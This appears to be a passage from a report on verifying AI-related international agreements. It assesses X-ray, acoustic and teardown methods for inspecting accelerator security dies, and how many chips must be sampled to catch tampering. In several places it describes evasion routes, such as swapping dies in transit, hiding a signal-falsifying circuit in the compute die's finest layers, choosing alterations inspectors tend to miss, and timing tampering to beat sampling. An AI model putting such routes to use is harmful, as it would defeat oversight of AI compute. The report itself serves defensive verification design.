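Holler and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged a chip with x-rays at a resolution of 14.6 nm in all three dimensions, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* reports that they first had to mill small cylinders out of the chip, because the sample had to rotate in the beam. The group then developed laminography, which rotates a flat sample around a tilted axis and needs no milling. Its instrument, described in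 *LamNI*, can cover an area of 12 by 12 mm by joining smaller scans.

In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used this method for something close to a treaty inspection. They imaged a chip made in a 16 nm process, extracted the pattern of its lowest metal layer and confirmed that the connections matched the design file. They then replaced a small part of the design file with a false pattern, and their software located the mismatch. The test covered one region of one layer, so it shows that automatic comparison works but not how small a change it would catch.

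The speed of these scans is a serious obstacle. If an instrument ran continuously at the rates below, a 20 mm² security die would take:

| Scan | Resolution | Area and time | Time for 20 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler and colleagues, overview | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm in 30 hours | 9 months |
| Holler and colleagues, detail | 19 nm | 40 µm circle in 60 hours | 109 years |
| Holler and colleagues, predicted | 50 nm | 1 mm² in under 30 hours | Under 25 days |

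The prediction assumes that better X-ray sources and optics will supply 10,000 times as much usable light. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the Swiss group has since reached a record resolution of 4 nm by taking short exposures and correcting for a wobble in the beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, and an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut that to one. But *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as still too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

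An inspector could limit detailed scans to the most sensitive circuits, such as the key store. Scanning random spots would be much less useful, because a circle 40 µm across covers only about a sixteen-thousandth of a 20 mm² die, and a handful of them would almost certainly miss a small hidden circuit.

The fastest X-ray sources are synchrotrons, which are the size of a building, and few states have one. Huang points out that someone could also swap the chip on the way to or from such a facility. A laboratory instrument would avoid this risk. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, built one at the US standards institute NIST from a modified electron microscope. The electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays that pass through the wiring to a detector. They resolved 160 nm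 wires on a chip made in a 130 nm process, with a resolution of 75–80 nm. Imaging a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours with their previous detector, and they believe less than two hours would have been enough. At two hours per region, a 20 mm² die would still take more than 12 years.

The NIST result supports using an older process for the security die, since its wires are wide enough for laboratory equipment to image. But Fonseca and colleagues first thinned the chip to about 12 µm, comprising 8.6 µm of silicon and six layers of wiring. Synchrotron methods also require thinning. The laminography study *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 6.2 kiloelectronvolt X-rays, and silicon absorbs more than half of such a beam within about 30 µm. A full-thickness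 die would block practically all of it. These methods can leave the circuits intact, but inspectors cannot use them on a security die inside a working accelerator.

Face-to-face bonding makes the images harder to interpret. According to the 2023 study, the tilted axis leaves some viewing directions unmeasured, so features along the depth of the chip remain ambiguous. In the NIST instrument, depth resolution should be about 1.6 times worse than sideways resolution. A bonded pair has two sets of wiring layers stacked with the bond between them, so uncertainty about depth could make it hard to tell which die a wire belongs to.

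Coarser X-ray tools may be more useful for checking connections after assembly. Fonseca and colleagues put the resolution of commercial instruments at 300 nm to 1 µm, which is sharp enough in principle to show microbumps, bond pads at a 9 µm pitch and interposer wires a few micrometres wide. Images of a complete accelerator package would probably be worse, because it is large and full of copper. If they were good enough, inspectors could look for an extra wire routed around the security die on an interposer. In a face-to-face stack, they could confirm that the pads meet, but the wires behind a tap soon reach the compute die's finest layers, which are too fine for these tools to resolve and are where a dishonest designer would put a circuit that feeds the security die false signals.

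### Sound and the quality of the bond

An inspector may also want to know whether anyone has separated two bonded dies and joined them again. A scanning acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into a part and records the echoes. Gaps reflect sound strongly, so the microscope is good at finding voids and surfaces that have come apart. Woychik and colleagues call it the principal tool for finding these defects, but warn that noise, limited resolution and weak contrast degrade its images of fine-pitch bonds.

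One proposal is to combine acoustic, X-ray and other images and train neural networks to find defects, adding artificial examples of rare defects because real ones are scarce. A treaty inspector would have even fewer examples, because there are no collections of images of packages that a state has secretly tampered with. Software trained on accidental defects might well miss careful, deliberate tampering.

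Chen and colleagues at Peking University used a finer acoustic method alongside their heat measurements. A laser pulse heats an aluminium film on the surface of the sample, and the film's sudden expansion sends a sound pulse downwards. The echo's delay gives the depth of whatever reflected it:

depth = speed of sound × delay / 2.

Chen and colleagues took the speed of sound in copper as 4,700 metres per second, at which a 550 nm layer returns an echo after about 0.23 nanoseconds. The echo from the bond differed in shape from the echo from an ordinary boundary between copper and insulator. They think the shape may partly reflect the condition of the bond.

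This might make it possible to record a bond's echo at the factory and compare it with a later reading. But the group could take its readings only after polishing the six-die stack at a shallow angle, which left less than a micrometre of material above the boundaries it measured. Neither work tests whether an inspector can detect tampering in an intact face-to-face pair.

Microbumps are larger and easier to image than hybrid bonds. They are also easier to remelt and replace, so a sound joint on an interposer is weaker evidence that nobody has changed the die.

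### Taking the die apart

An electron microscope can image the smallest transistors in current use, but only at an exposed surface. Inspectors therefore remove the die's layers one at a time and photograph each, which destroys the die.

In 2023, Puschner, Becker and colleagues carried out the most relevant experiment. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they had chips made on four processes (28, 40, 65 and 90 nm) and the original design files. They could not alter finished chips, so one team member changed the files to create 40 small mismatches. The others searched for these without knowing what or where they were. They took several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers, and their software compared the standard cells in the images, the small building blocks of digital logic, with the files.

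The team found 37 of the 40 mismatches, including every one at 40 nm and above. The three misses were at 28 nm, where a speck of dust can hide a row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about 13 for every real mismatch. Inspectors could dismiss many of these by checking the same place on a second die, because a change to the factory's mask appears on every die and dust rarely lands in the same spot twice.

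These results are good evidence that inspectors could check a small security die made in an older process, but they do not cover every kind of alteration. Huang describes hardware Trojans that change only the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves, and says that electron microscopes, ptychography and infrared cameras would not detect them. Holler and colleagues suggest that their X-ray microscope could detect these elements by their fluorescence, but do not report testing this on a Trojan.

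Teardown is simplest for a side-mounted die. Inspectors can open the package, take the die off the interposer and work down from its wired face as they would with any other die. The prover can keep the compute die, which matters if the prover regards that die's wiring as secret.

Inspectors cannot lift a die off a hybrid bond, so they have to grind into the stack. Chen and colleagues showed that this is possible by polishing their six-die stack until they reached a bond, although those dies were bonded face to back. If the security die is on top, inspectors can grind from its back and stop at the bond, revealing little of the compute die. If the security die is underneath, they have to approach from the interposer side or grind through the whole compute die.

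Continuing the inspection past the bond into the compute die would show what each tap connects to, and so whether the die contains a circuit for falsifying signals. But the prover would have to let inspectors map part of its most valuable chip, and Petrie and Aarne want a design that third parties can verify without such disclosure.

### How many samples inspectors need

Inspectors cannot take every die apart, so they have to choose some at random. Rearranging the formula for Petrie's random workload checks gives the number of samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad unit, if a fraction *f* of a large stock is bad and every examination is reliable:

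*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

This gives 299 samples if 1 per cent are bad and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. Suppose, as before, that a security die costs 2 units, a compute die 100 and a finished package 450. The value destroyed would then be:

| What inspectors take apart | 299 samples | 2,995 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bare security dies | 598 | 5,990 |
| Security dies bonded to compute dies | 30,498 | 305,490 |
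| Finished packages | 134,550 | 1,347,750 |

At these invented prices, sampling finished packages costs 225 times as much as sampling bare dies. The difference looks decisive, but it depends on how many bad chips the inspectors have to be able to find. For small values of *f*, *n* is about 3/*f*, so

share of the stock destroyed ≈ 3 / number of bad units.

A prover that wanted 10,000 unmonitored chips for a secret training run would risk exposure if inspectors destroyed only 0.03 per cent of its accelerators, whatever the size of its stock. To detect 1,000 bad chips, inspectors would have to destroy 0.3 per cent. The share reaches 3 per cent at around 100 bad chips, which is more than the 1–2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guess operators would normally accept, but 100 chips would contribute little to a frontier training run. Destroying whole packages therefore seems affordable for enforcing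 a cap on large-scale training, even with a face-to-face design, though the cost matters more if the treaty has to catch small violations.

The calculation also assumes that the examination catches every bad unit sampled. If it caught 37 in every 40, as the Bochum team did with its mismatches, inspectors would need 323 samples instead of 299. But the misses are unlikely to be random. A prover that knew which changes inspectors tend to miss would make one of those, and taking apart more dies would not help.

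The right mix of methods depends on the threat. A factory that alters the mask puts the same change in every security die, so inspectors need only a few samples but must examine them thoroughly. A prover that swaps in fake dies later may do so in only a small share of packages, and the fakes may look different from the genuine dies. Against that threat, photographing many packages in infrared could be better than completely tearing down a few.

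*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests speeding up teardown by having each team expose a different layer on a separate die. Each complete map of a ten-layer die would then use up ten copies, so 299 maps would take 2,990 dies. At 2 units each, these would still cost far less than 299 finished packages. The method suits a search for mask changes but is much weaker against rare fakes, because inspectors would see only one layer of each die and a fake might differ in another.

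### Sampling before and after assembly

With both placements, inspectors can sample the security dies while they are still separate, when examination is cheapest and most complete. Inspectors can reach the front, back and edges of each die without putting a compute die at risk. Vashistha and colleagues nevertheless call for checks on the dies, the interposer and the finished package, because each stage gives someone a new opportunity to interfere.

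Anyone who handles the dies after sampling could replace them. A side-mounted die may need only solder bumps and assembly after sampling, while a hybrid-bonded die may still need a final pad layer, polishing or thinning, all of which alter it. Sampling just before bonding would cover most of this work, but not the bond or the compute die's side of it.

Nuclear disarmament specialists have considered a similar problem with the instruments that would confirm whether a sealed container holds a warhead. The host worries that the instrument will reveal the weapon's design, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. One solution is to build several identical instruments, choose one at random to measure the warhead and let the inspector take another apart. Neither side knows in advance how each instrument will be used, so rigging any of them is risky.

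Security dies for inspection should be chosen at random after the last step at which anyone could alter them, and the chosen samples should not go into service. Both parties would also have to jointly guard the remaining dies until assembly, or the inspection would show only that the samples were genuine.

The comparison no longer holds once the chips are in use. Inspectors can lock a few warhead instruments away between visits, but the prover would keep perhaps hundreds of thousands of accelerators for years, so the parties would also have to sample finished packages from the data centres. If they took 60 a year from a large stock, they would have 300 samples after five years and a 95 per cent chance of finding tampering that affected 1 per cent of packages throughout the period. If the prover tampered with that 1 per cent only in the fifth year, the chance would be 45 per cent, because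 only that year's 60 samples could reveal it.

The prover might object that a used package could still contain traces of its models or data. It could erase the memory before handing the package over, but only under supervision, since erasure might also destroy evidence of tampering. A side-mounted die would make the objection easier to resolve, because inspectors could remove it and leave the memory and compute die with the prover. With a face-to-face pair, the compute die would have to go to the laboratory as well.
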